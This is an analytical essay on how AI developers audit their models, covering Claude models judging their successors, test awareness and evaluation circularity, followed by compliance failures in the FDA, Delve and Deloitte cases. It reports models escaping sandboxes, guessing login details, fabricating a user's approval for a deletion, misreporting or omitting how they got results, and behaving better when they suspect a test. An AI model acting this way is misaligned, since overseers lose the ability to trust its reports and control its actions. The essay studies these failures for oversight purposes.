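In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models were now doing much of the evaluation work. The post quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who credited Anthropic with publishing what most companies would not, but added that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and wanted independent evaluators with real authority. In a second post on the model's system card, Mowshowitz judged the release of Opus 4.6 correct but thought the process behind it was breaking down. His two views are compatible because an unreliable process can still reach the right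 answer, especially when the model is well short of the danger the process is meant to detect.

Anthropic also did not base the release on automated tests alone. Opus 4.6's scores had roughly reached the level at which they could no longer rule out that the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees to judge this. None of the 16 thought the model could do so with existing or near-future tools, though some thought it might with powerful enough tools. Corrupted test software could not easily have changed what these employees had seen in their own work, but they worked for the developer and so were not independent in the sense that an audit requires.

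### How an automated behavioural audit works

Anthropic's broadest test of whether a model behaves as intended is its automated behavioural audit, which works much like Petri. The audit has grown quickly. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes about 4,100 sessions and 2,100 scenarios. The 5.1 models are the same model with different safeguards, with Fable on general release and Mythos for vetted users.

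Each session starts with a short description of a situation, usually written by a person. An auditing agent, which Anthropic calls the investigator, builds the situation around the target. As in Petri, it plays both the user and the target's tools. It also writes the target's instructions, and it can insert replies that the target never gave to see whether the target will carry on in the same way. The investigator can also rewind and try another approach, so one session can contain dozens of conversations. In some sessions the target works on a real but isolated computer, which may hold copies of Anthropic's own code or the opening of a real work session.

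A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen dimensions, such as cooperation with fraud and false claims to have finished a task. The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. The averages therefore depend heavily on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. Such comparisons help a developer choose between versions, but they don't establish whether a model's conduct is acceptable, which is what a regulator has to decide.

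Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models, but it was more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. This is the fault that would matter most to a hospital whose callers say they are patients.

### Claude models as auditors of Claude models

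Mythos 5 and a "helpful-only" variant of it did most of the work of auditing their successor, Mythos 5.1, which did not audit itself. The helpful-only variant lacks the usual safeguards, so it won't refuse to play a malicious user. Other Claude models took part elsewhere in the assessment.

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Writing the audit scenarios | Mostly people |
| Probing the target | Mythos 5 and its helpful-only variant |
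| Scoring the audit transcripts | Mythos 5 |
| Screening training sessions for cheating | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Looking for reasoning the target did not express | A Claude-based investigator, with people reviewing the findings |
| Comparing the draft report with internal discussions | Mythos 5 |

Human experts also read hundreds of transcripts, out of tens of thousands that the tests produced.

An earlier model from the same family has one clear advantage as a judge over the model being tested. Mythos 5 would not have an unwanted goal that first emerged while Anthropic was training Mythos 5.1. But it could miss a fault that both models acquired from shared data or methods.

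Anthropic tests its models for self-favouring by having them score a transcript of unacceptable behaviour, telling them either that Claude wrote it or that another company's model did. Any difference between the two scores comes from the label. Mythos 5.1 scored transcripts 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told they were Claude's, and Anthropic called it the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 with a clear bias of this kind. The bias was under 0.2 points for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, according to *Section 4b* of the summary of the Mythos Preview card. Mythos 5 judged the September audit, so the new bias matters more for anything Mythos 5.1 judges later.

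A bias of 0.1 points is small, but the check may understate the problem. A judge that recognised Claude's style would be equally lenient under both labels, so the measured bias would be zero. Labels also made little difference in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, even where models strongly favoured their own work. If the judge doesn't recognise something as a fault, changing the label won't change the score.

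The rankings provide some reassurance. If Mythos 5 judged all the models in the comparison, as the card implies, it rated its own conduct worse than that of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. And if the judge were equally lenient towards every Claude model, the leniency would cancel out when Anthropic compares those models with each other, though not when it compares them with rival models or a fixed standard.

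### When the tester is weaker than the model

An earlier model used as the tester may be less capable than the target. Mythos 5.1 learned some of its skills by being rewarded for completing computer tasks. Early in this training, people reading the transcripts noticed that some tasks rewarded the model for guessing login details it had not been given. In a follow-up test, all of Anthropic's models tried to guess login details in every run. About half of the computer-use environments encouraged or allowed shortcuts.

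Anthropic had checked these environments beforehand, but with older models that could not find some of the shortcuts. It also had not rechecked old environments after improving its process. It has since found that weaker models catch more of the problems when given much more computing time and better instructions, which partly makes up for their weakness.

Security tests by Gray Swan, an outside company, had a similar weakness. They measure how often an attacker can hijack a coding agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Gray Swan had trained its original attacking software against earlier Claude models. It trained a newer version for longer and on more varied attacks, and both versions used the same 40 scenarios.

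| Target | Successful attempts, original attacker | Successful attempts, newer attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

With the newer attacker, Opus 5 went from second best to worst. Anthropic regards this attacker as a stress test, far more favourable to attackers than real conditions. Fable's safeguards also pass some requests to an older model, so its figures partly describe that model. Even so, the ranking of models can depend on how strong the tester is, and Anthropic considers its audit scores best suited to comparing models.

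### Claude's review of the assessment

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment". Similar reviews accompany Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In the September card, the reviewer was Mythos 5, not the model under assessment. Anthropic gave it a near-final draft of the alignment section, access to many of the company's internal message channels, and helper agents it could direct. Anthropic told it to look for material misrepresentations and important omissions, and to avoid reading discussions of earlier reviews.

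Mythos 5 called the draft "an accurate and unusually candid summary". The figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its reservations, it wrote, "concern selection rather than accuracy", and there were three:

- Staff had grouped an incident in the card with two other worrying observations, which the card covered only in aggregate.
- The draft left out a borderline audit result about sensitive content.
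- The list of the audit's blind spots omitted some that staff had identified, including "thin scenario coverage for certain rare but serious behaviors".

Anthropic agreed with the broad conclusions. It said it needed a third party's permission to describe the two observations and considered both less concerning than the incident it had reported. It had left out the audit result, it said, because the difference could have been due to chance. It also said that no feasible number of sessions could measure rare behaviours well, and it regarded this as a permanent limit of behavioural testing.

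The arithmetic in that last reply is correct. If a behaviour occurred in one session in 10,000, an audit of 4,100 sessions would have about a 34% chance of including it at least once. But the reviewer complained that there were too few scenarios for such behaviours. Scenarios designed to provoke a rare behaviour can make it much more common in the test, which is a reason to write more of them. The reply about chance is reasonable for a single result, provided the company treats favourable results within the margin of error the same way.

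Because Mythos 5 could compare the draft with the conversations behind it, a review like this can establish whether a report matches what the staff knew and discussed. But if everyone at the company had overlooked a fault, those conversations would not mention it and the draft would still look accurate. Outsiders usually can't check a report against what the staff knew and discussed. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, researchers at the Norwegian institute compared cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability but did not test the models.

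Mythos 5 had also scored the audit transcripts, so it was reviewing a report that relied partly on those scores. An accountant in that position would face a self-review threat. The company also wrote the reviewer's instructions, which allowed for leaving out commercially sensitive material.

The praise is hard to weigh without knowing how often Mythos 5 would approve a misleading draft. Anthropic could measure this by removing important findings from some drafts and counting how many of the omissions Mythos 5 reports. Even without such a test, the objections are more useful than the praise because they alerted readers to two observations that the card does not describe individually, and Anthropic confirmed that both exist.

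### What outsiders found first

The most important admission in the September card is that outside evaluators, not Anthropic's internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents. These include incidents during cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic had already made public, and a milder one that the card describes.

In the milder case, an outside partner placed Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. The model could send code to a compiler outside the sandbox, and in one of thousands of trials it used this route to read files it was not supposed to see. Anthropic rated the severity low because the model had not hidden what it did, changed anything outside the test or searched for weaknesses. The partner called it a borderline case and fixed the flaw that had allowed the access.

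The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test, which the partner had also missed the first time. Opus 5 took the test only after the repair, so its clean result does not show what it would have done before. Outside testers also make mistakes in their methods. Gray Swan discovered that models had been reasoning in some of its earlier tests, although Anthropic had published those results as coming from models with extended reasoning switched off.

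Because of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", even though its models' audit scores had been improving. In July 2026 it described Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the audit. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 then achieved the best scores of any model so far, but the company's *System Card* (2026) for that model left the risk rating at "low". Anthropic evidently treats a record audit score as only one piece of evidence.

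An automated system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of its models found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation in which the user gave it. If a company kept that exchange as proof of human approval, it would be relying on evidence written by the model that needed the approval.

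Omissions may be a more common problem than invented statements. In 0.18% of training sessions, an automated screen found that Mythos 5.1's final report contradicted what the model had done, though Anthropic built the screen to flag only clear-cut cases. When the solution to a coding task had leaked into the model's files, the model used it without disclosing this 70.1% of the time. The figures come from different settings and are not directly comparable, but they suggest that anyone relying on a model's own account of its work should ask how it got its results, as well as whether its statements are true.

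Outside testing can also cover less than readers may assume. The announcement of Opus 5.5 lists METR among the external evaluators, but METR (2026) says it examined how the model might speed up AI research and did not attempt to assess the model's alignment. METR's participation is therefore no evidence for or against the results of the behavioural audit. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's published summary before METR approved the final text.

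Even when an outsider produces a relevant measurement, the developer usually decides what follows from it. One of Anthropic's risk thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace of the company's progress in AI research. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026), Anthropic concluded that its use of the model had not doubled that pace. METR had estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3, but for a later internal model, so the two findings do not strictly conflict. thezvi argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that figures so close to the threshold could not support Anthropic's confidence. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

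### Known blind spots

Anthropic lists seven blind spots in the September audit, two of which concern realism. Invented situations may not unfold as real ones would, and flaws in a simulated computer can reveal to the model that it is in a test. Starting tests from real work sessions helps, but Anthropic does this sparingly, partly because a transcript from one model is an unnatural starting point for another.

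Five other limitations concern coverage. The audit included few very long tasks, although a user may need many turns to talk a model into something harmful. Most sessions were in English. When a scenario called for several AI agents, the investigator played all the others, which may not reproduce how separate models interact. The audit also did not look for subtle changes in a model's behaviour after a user gets past its safeguards, and it had too few tasks that cannot be completed within the rules.

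Impossible tasks are an example of how a gap in testing can affect a conclusion. A model that never leaves its sandbox when a task is easy may do so when there is no other way to succeed. Anthropic has since expanded this part of its testing. For Mythos 5.2, it ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

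The audit also mostly tests a model rather than the product people use. Fable passes some risky requests to older models, which may answer requests that the newer model would have refused. When Anthropic ran a smaller audit with these safeguards on, Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. However, the older models are also less able to give dangerous help.

### When the model suspects a test

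The fall in sandbox escapes could mean that newer models behave better, or that they are better at recognising tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than Anthropic's other recent models did. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a similar warning in the August risk report, that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

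A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic checks for this with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In one long simulated conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 supported an emotionally dependent user and behaved well throughout. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the tool's output repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise. A Claude-based investigator reads this output, mostly for transcripts that automated monitoring has already flagged, so the method is unlikely to reveal much about transcripts the monitoring did not flag.

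Anthropic applied a related method to the audit of Mythos 5.2. A judge model classified 43% of transcripts as ones in which Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares this with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

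A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias an audit in either direction. The model may behave better in order to pass. But Anthropic found a pattern in Mythos 5.1 in which the model believed its environment was fake and took a forbidden action anyway, so it might behave better in real use than in the audit.

An outside experiment found a large effect in the more worrying direction, with a model behaving better when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very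 tentative. Because the model was told about the test, the experiment also doesn't show how a model behaves when it works this out for itself.

However, better recognition of tests probably doesn't explain most of the fall in sandbox escapes. Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the escape rate dropped from 21% to 3.3%, while the share of audit transcripts affected by test awareness rose only from 35% to 36%. A real improvement seems the likelier explanation for that drop, although the two measures come from different tests and awareness could have risen more in the sandbox than in the audit.

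### Tests that steer training

Even if the judge is accurate and the model never detects signs that it is being tested, a test stops being independent evidence once developers use its results to decide how to train the model. They will keep changing the model until it passes, and some changes may remove the symptom the test measures without fixing the underlying fault.

In the stricter audit from the earlier example, one pass raises an auditor's confidence from 70% to 92%. Suppose the developer adjusts the model after each failure and tries again, for up to five attempts in total, but never fixes the underlying fault. If a non-compliant model has an independent 20% chance of passing each attempt, it will eventually pass 67% of the time, while a compliant one almost always will. A pass then raises confidence to only 78%, and an outsider who sees only the final result can't tell how many attempts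 it took.

Liu and colleagues' experiment is a mild example of circularity. They trained a judge model on its own scores, and it improved most on the prompts they had used to decide when to stop training.

Anthropic tests its models continuously during the later stages of training, so staff see results while they can still act on them. To avoid fitting models to the tests, it keeps the tests separate from training. Except where it says otherwise, none of the evaluations in the alignment section use the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as training, and many cover behaviour that training doesn't directly target. This should stop a model from learning the answers to particular test questions. It does less to stop staff from choosing training tasks in response to test results. If they know that a model did badly on tests of whether it falsely claims to have finished tasks, they can write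 new training tasks on that subject without copying the test scenarios.

Separation also can't stop a model from learning general ways to satisfy a grader. During training on long programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 often reasoned about how its work would be graded, even when its instructions mentioned no grader. In alignment-related training tasks, Anthropic found such reasoning about 5% of the time by the end of training. Anthropic considers it more worrying in those tasks, because a model that is thinking about the grader may learn to look aligned.

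The published results also include failures. Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, and it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. A developer that trained until every score improved would not have had these results to report, so they are decent evidence that Anthropic had not fitted the model closely to its tests. They don't show which of the good scores reflect a real improvement.

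It would also be unreasonable to ask developers not to act on what they find. After discovering the tasks that rewarded password guessing, Anthropic removed them from future training and added others that discourage shortcuts. The practical remedy is to use some tests to improve the model and reserve others for the release decision. For example, one of Anthropic's browser security tests uses 110 environments that the company keeps out of training. A reserved test becomes less useful each time developers change the model in response to a failure, so they need a steady supply of new tests.

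Outside evaluators can provide tests that the developer has never seen, as the partner with the compiler did. That advantage fades once they report their findings. By the time Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it had added scenarios based on real incidents to its own testing. Good results on those scenarios are weaker evidence about the next unexpected way out of a sandbox than results from a new outside test would be.

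## Cases and surveys of compliance records produced by machine

Developers that publish system cards employ specialists who can question an automated result. Many organisations that use AI for compliance work have few such specialists, and some use AI for that reason. Regulators, customers and government departments still receive these organisations' records as proof. In 2025 and 2026, people found several failures by comparing a record with something its producer had not written, such as the regulation or the sources the record cited.

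### A drug maker whose AI agents wrote its procedures

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces Current Good Manufacturing Practice, a set of regulations on how US drug makers must make, test and document medicines. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, describes an October 2025 inspection of Purolea, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make a batch.

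The inspectors found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, the work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specifications. The company replied that it had not known validation was legally required because its AI agent had never told it so.

A specification states what the finished drug must be like, a procedure tells staff how to make it, and a batch record shows whether they followed the procedure. If the agent left process validation out of all these documents, staff could follow every instruction, complete every record and still break the law. Checking the batch records against the procedures would not reveal the omission, because the step was missing from both, and any other check based on the agent's rules would have the same gap. Finding the omission required comparing the documents with the regulation, and the FDA's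 inspectors seem to have been the first to do so.

That comparison was the job of Purolea's quality unit, the group responsible for approving a drug company's procedures and specifications. The FDA found that the unit had not made sure that procedures existed or that staff followed them, and had not reviewed batch records before the company released its products.

Purolea's violation was failing to check that the documents it drafted with AI were accurate and met the regulations. The FDA does not object to companies drafting documents with AI. Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

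Such a review works only if the reviewer knows what the regulations require. Purolea said it did not, so the same people could have reviewed the records and approved the same omission. Recchia and colleagues similarly found that people without subject knowledge failed to reject GPT-4's wrong answers. The FDA also advised Purolea to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation and judge whether its corrections had worked. An outsider who already knows the regulations is more likely to notice a missing requirement.

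In the letter, the FDA also criticises Purolea for accepting its suppliers' test certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Under the regulations, a manufacturer may use a supplier's results if it confirms the identity of the ingredient itself and validates the supplier's analyses at suitable intervals. Relying on a supplier's certificate raises much the same problem as relying on an AI agent's procedure, but the FDA requires periodic validation for the supplier and human clearance of every output for the agent. The stricter treatment is reasonable for a company that had never measured how often its agent was wrong. The FDA doesn't say in the letter whether a company with good measurements of its agent's error rate could review only a sample of the outputs.

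It is hard to say how much of the failure AI caused. The inspectors also saw insects, filth and leaves in the building, and Purolea had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. A company with these problems might have missed process validation anyway. The company gave its explanation about the agent after inspectors had found the fault, and the letter doesn't record what staff had asked the agent to do.

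### The allegations against Delve

Software companies often have to convince business customers that they protect data. In the United States the usual proof is a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's security measures, known as controls. A Type II report also covers how well the controls worked over a period of time. The start-up Delve sells software that prepares companies for these audits, and for many of its customers the period was three months. Two Massachusetts Institute of Technology dropouts founded Delve in 2023, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

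In a normal SOC 2 audit, the company describes its systems, and the auditor designs tests, carries them out, and then writes up the results and a conclusion. DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the start-up of that name had reversed this order by writing the auditor's conclusion before any evidence existed. DeepDelver is an anonymous author who describes working for a Delve customer and investigating with people from other customers.

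The main evidence is a spreadsheet that became public in December 2025, with links to hundreds of draft reports. Some customers had not yet supplied a company description, a network diagram or a signature, but according to DeepDelver, their drafts already contained the tests, the results and the auditor's final conclusion. One row, filled mostly with the letter "g", had produced a draft that included an independent auditor's report. This suggests that the auditor's text did not depend on what the customer entered, although the row is not suspicious in itself, since developers often test software with dummy values.

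Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, 493 contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the sentence comes from the section in which a company describes its own systems, and many companies use standard wording there.

The test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because there had been none, and all 259 left the same word out of that statement. All of them also reported that no customer had left and that no key roles had changed significantly. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping every customer during the period, the chance of all 259 doing so would be less than 2 in a million. Even at 99% each, it would be only about 7%. Another entry listed cybersecurity insurance as the control but gave a result about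 cyber incidents, a mismatch that an auditor who read the entry should have noticed.

Duos Edge, the only company whose draft lacked the common sentence, had written its own detailed description of its systems. Its draft still had the same tests and conclusions as the others, so the auditor's part apparently did not change with the system description.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company conducts audits or issues reports. The table sets its reply beside the main allegations.

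| Part of the audit | Allegation | Delve's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and board minutes | Delve supplied finished documents, including minutes of meetings that never happened | These are templates, and customers must review and change them |
| Tests and results | Drafts contained results before customers had supplied information | Licensed auditors test the controls independently after the draft stage |
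| Auditor's conclusion | Delve wrote it, and audit firms signed it without real checks | Only independent, licensed auditors issue final reports and opinions |
| Shared wording | Delve filled in one template for hundreds of customers | Common standards make overlap normal, and auditors supplied the templates |
| Automation | Customers did most of the work by hand | The platform has more than 120 automated integrations and subservices |

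Common standards can explain why many reports list the same controls and describe them in the same words, but not why the same events did not occur at any of 259 companies. Delve's better argument is that the documents were drafts, and that a template could contain expected results as placeholders for the auditor to replace after testing. DeepDelver replies that the reports customers later published match their drafts except for the signature, and gives a few companies as examples. If the same is true of hundreds of final reports, Delve's argument fails.

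The allegations rest on the leaked documents and customers' accounts, not on any finding by a court or regulator. Accorp, the audit firm that DeepDelver links to most of the SOC 2 reports, has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate.

### What happened after the allegations

Delve soon offered its customers free repeat audits by independent auditors and free penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. In the same announcement, it promised to label its templates more clearly and to let customers communicate directly with their auditors.

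Kaushik, the company's chief executive, later apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and admitted that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and had halted all automation that touched audit workflows. Kaushik still denied the central allegations and blamed a cyberattacker who had supposedly bought the product under false pretences and copied internal data for a smear campaign.

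Kaushik describes the spreadsheet as Delve's own audit tracking document, so it is probably not a forgery, though Kaushik also says that the posts mix fabricated claims with data taken out of context. Even if an attacker stole the documents, that wouldn't change what they contain.

The Tech reported in April that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, had dropped the company. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names three customers that announced moves to rival platforms. These decisions reflect a loss of confidence but don't establish which account is true. The results of the repeat audits would be better evidence, especially if the customers had chosen the auditors themselves.

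A company can have good security even if its compliance report is worthless. Scape, a Delve customer, said in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls existed and that the open question was whether Delve had properly verified them. This was Scape's own assessment, after a review on the day it learned of the allegations, but the distinction between having controls and having them verified is sound. A buyer still learns nothing about a supplier from a conclusion that the auditor would have reached whatever the evidence. Companies that relied on flawed certifications can also be held liable, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out.

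### Alleged fabrication and real automation

Most of the misconduct alleged in the Delve case needed no AI, although the case is often described as an AI scandal. Copying a conclusion into hundreds of documents takes only a template and a short script. DeepDelver complains that the product had almost no real AI and that most of its integrations were forms for uploading screenshots. A program that read a customer's security settings directly would have produced better evidence than a screenshot, which an employee can take once and never update. On DeepDelver's account, then, customers got too little automation. Kaushik disputes this and points to more than 600 automated tests. Neither account is a reason to distrust a program that reads a setting and records it accurately.

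Delve's AI did help answer the security questionnaires that buyers send to suppliers. Both sides agree that it completed about 70% of one questionnaire, which Kaushik cites as proof that the AI works. The figure measures completion rather than accuracy, and DeepDelver says that dozens of the answers were false. The AI had drawn on the supplier's policies, which came from Delve's templates and described safeguards the supplier did not have, such as tests of restoring data from backups. This evidence is circular even if nobody intended to deceive, because a buyer could take the agreement between the policies and the answers as confirmation when both came from the same templates.

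Some buyers never opened the SOC 2 report, while others avoided being misled by asking for the underlying material. The policies also claimed a 200-hour penetration test, but when a buyer asked for the test report, DeepDelver's company had none to send because nobody had done the test.

Staff at DeepDelver's company knew that the policies were inaccurate but adopted them anyway, because rewriting them would have taken a week. They also noticed the false questionnaire answers before they went out, but kept quiet to win contracts. Automation bias doesn't explain this, since the staff did not believe the machine. Requiring a person to approve each record would not have helped, because a person already did. The process lacked a reviewer who had nothing to lose by rejecting a false statement.

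### Why accountants now compare several reports

Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises buyers to be curious when dozens or hundreds of organisations all report zero incidents. A buyer who receives only one report can't see this pattern, and it is entirely plausible for a single company to report no incidents and no departing customers.

In the United States, accountants inspect the work of other accounting firms in a process called peer review, and these reviewers can see more than one SOC 2 file. In May 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national body, issued them an alert about SOC 2 work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. The article doesn't mention Delve, and in February, before the allegations became widely known, the journal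 had already published a warning about promises of fast and easy SOC work.

The AICPA is concerned that some firms rely on outside software platforms without using their own judgement. Reviewers should find out which platforms a firm uses, whether it finishes its audits implausibly fast, and whether it adapts the work to each client. If the answers suggest a higher risk, reviewers may select several audits, often about five, led by different partners. They then compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, controls, sample sizes and testing procedures.

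A firm that does not properly design its audits around each client's risks has not followed professional standards. A peer reviewer will probably class such audits as "nonconforming", which makes an adverse report more likely. The firm may then have to change its quality management or have an outsider review its completed work. The AICPA also has specialists recheck some of the peer reviewers' conclusions.

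Comparing five audit reports is usually enough to detect widespread copying. Suppose a firm uses one template for half of its audits, and a reviewer always recognises two copies when they are side by side. A random sample of five reports has an 81% chance of including at least two copies. If the firm uses the template for only one audit in ten, the chance falls to 8%. Reviewing a single report would never reveal the copying, however widespread it was.

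Similar wording is only a rough sign of copying. Two small companies that use the same cloud provider may legitimately have similar controls, and a language model could easily reword the same unsupported conclusion so that each client's report looks different. Comparing sample sizes and risk assessments is a better test because these should depend on the client. The surest check is to pick a few results and ask for the evidence behind them.

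### An assurance report with invented references

An outside reviewer's work can also go unchecked. In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published an assurance review by Deloitte Australia, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The review examined the Targeted Compliance Framework, a partly automated system that penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

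The department published a corrected version in October 2025, with a disclosure that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for part of the work. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

The errors matter because references in an assurance report let readers trace claims to sources that the reviewer did not write. An invented reference looks the same as a real one, so it gives readers confidence without giving them anything to check. The errors don't show that Deloitte was wrong about the welfare system. Deloitte missed the problem in its internal review, and the department missed it when accepting the report. Rudge caught it because he knew the field well enough to doubt that some of the works existed.

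A simple program could have searched library catalogues and court databases for every title before publication, but someone has to read a real source to judge whether it supports the claim attached to it. That reading is the check most likely to be skipped when time is short.

### What surveys of compliance teams add

Cases like these become public because something has gone wrong, while correct records attract no warning letters or leaks, so a collection of failures cannot show how often machine-produced evidence is sound. Writing about Delve, Mondaq similarly notes that there is no way to tell how widespread the alleged practices are. Ten known bad records could be 10% of the total or one in a million. To estimate the rate, experts would have to check a random sample of records against the facts.

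Surveys at least include organisations where nothing went wrong, but they rely on people's reports about their own workplaces. Compliance Week and konaAI's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026) asked 193 leaders in compliance, ethics, risk and audit. More than 83% reported using AI, but only about 25% said their organisation had a strong governance framework for it. konaAI sells compliance software to the kind of people who answered, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as strong. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that many organisations adopted AI before settling how to supervise it, though these figures don't measure the quality of the resulting records.

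Sapio Research ran a larger survey of 1,000 senior leaders in IT, operations and business transformation, rather than compliance specialists. According to Help Net Security's *AI compliance issues hit 2 in 5 large companies* (2026), 40% of large companies had an AI-related compliance or governance issue in the previous 12 months. The leaders said process problems had contributed to 84% of the incidents.

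The researchers attribute this to companies inserting AI into workflows designed for people. Checks then come at the wrong point, and no one records when work changes hands. An auditor may later find no record of how the company reached a decision. In a separate survey of 5,000 employees who use AI or automation, most worried that their own use of AI would cause a compliance problem. Many redid work by hand when they could not tell how the system had reached its answer, and official records may not show this human review.

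The 40% is a share of companies, so it is weak evidence about individual records. If a company produces 1,000 AI-assisted records a year, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing an issue, the company has about a 39% chance of at least one issue that year. The survey result is therefore compatible with a very low error rate, but also with a much higher one if companies overlook most of their errors.

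### Do companies that skip checks get more fines?

Hodge (2026) reports in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* that compliance teams that skip checks on AI-generated output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that check it. In October, Corporate Compliance Insights (2026) had already summarised what is probably the same survey as showing that skipping human review "triples" the fine rate. That word implies that skipping review causes fines, which a survey comparing two groups can't establish.

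*Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, 2026) probably describes this survey too. The respondents worked in sustainability, compliance, legal affairs, or health, safety and environment at multinational companies. Among compliance teams, 40% always or often acted on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review.

The sponsor appears to be Enhesa, which tracks regulatory changes for businesses. It has a commercial interest in the result, because companies worried about errors in general-purpose AI are likely customers. This interest doesn't justify dismissing the finding, but it makes the full figures more important. The public summaries give the ratio but not the number of respondents or the two fine rates behind it.

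Those numbers matter because fines are fairly rare. Suppose 80 of 200 respondents skipped checks and 12 of them reported a fine, compared with 6 of the 120 who did not skip checks. The rates would be 15% and 5%, a ratio of 3. With so few fines, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.2 to 7.7, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than 3.

A very large sample would not settle the question of cause either. Overstretched teams may skip checks because they lack time, and they may also file reports late or miss inspections. Suppose 20% of overstretched teams and 4% of well-staffed teams get fined, whether or not they check AI output. If 80% of the teams that skip checks are overstretched, but only 10% of those that check are, then 16.8% of the teams that skip checks would be fined, compared with 5.6% of those that check. The rate would be three times as high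 even though checking made no difference.

Timing could distort the ratio in the other direction. A company may start checking everything after it is fined, and would then count as a fined team that checks. This would make skipping checks look safer than it is. Some of the fines may also have been unrelated to AI, or have come before the company used it.

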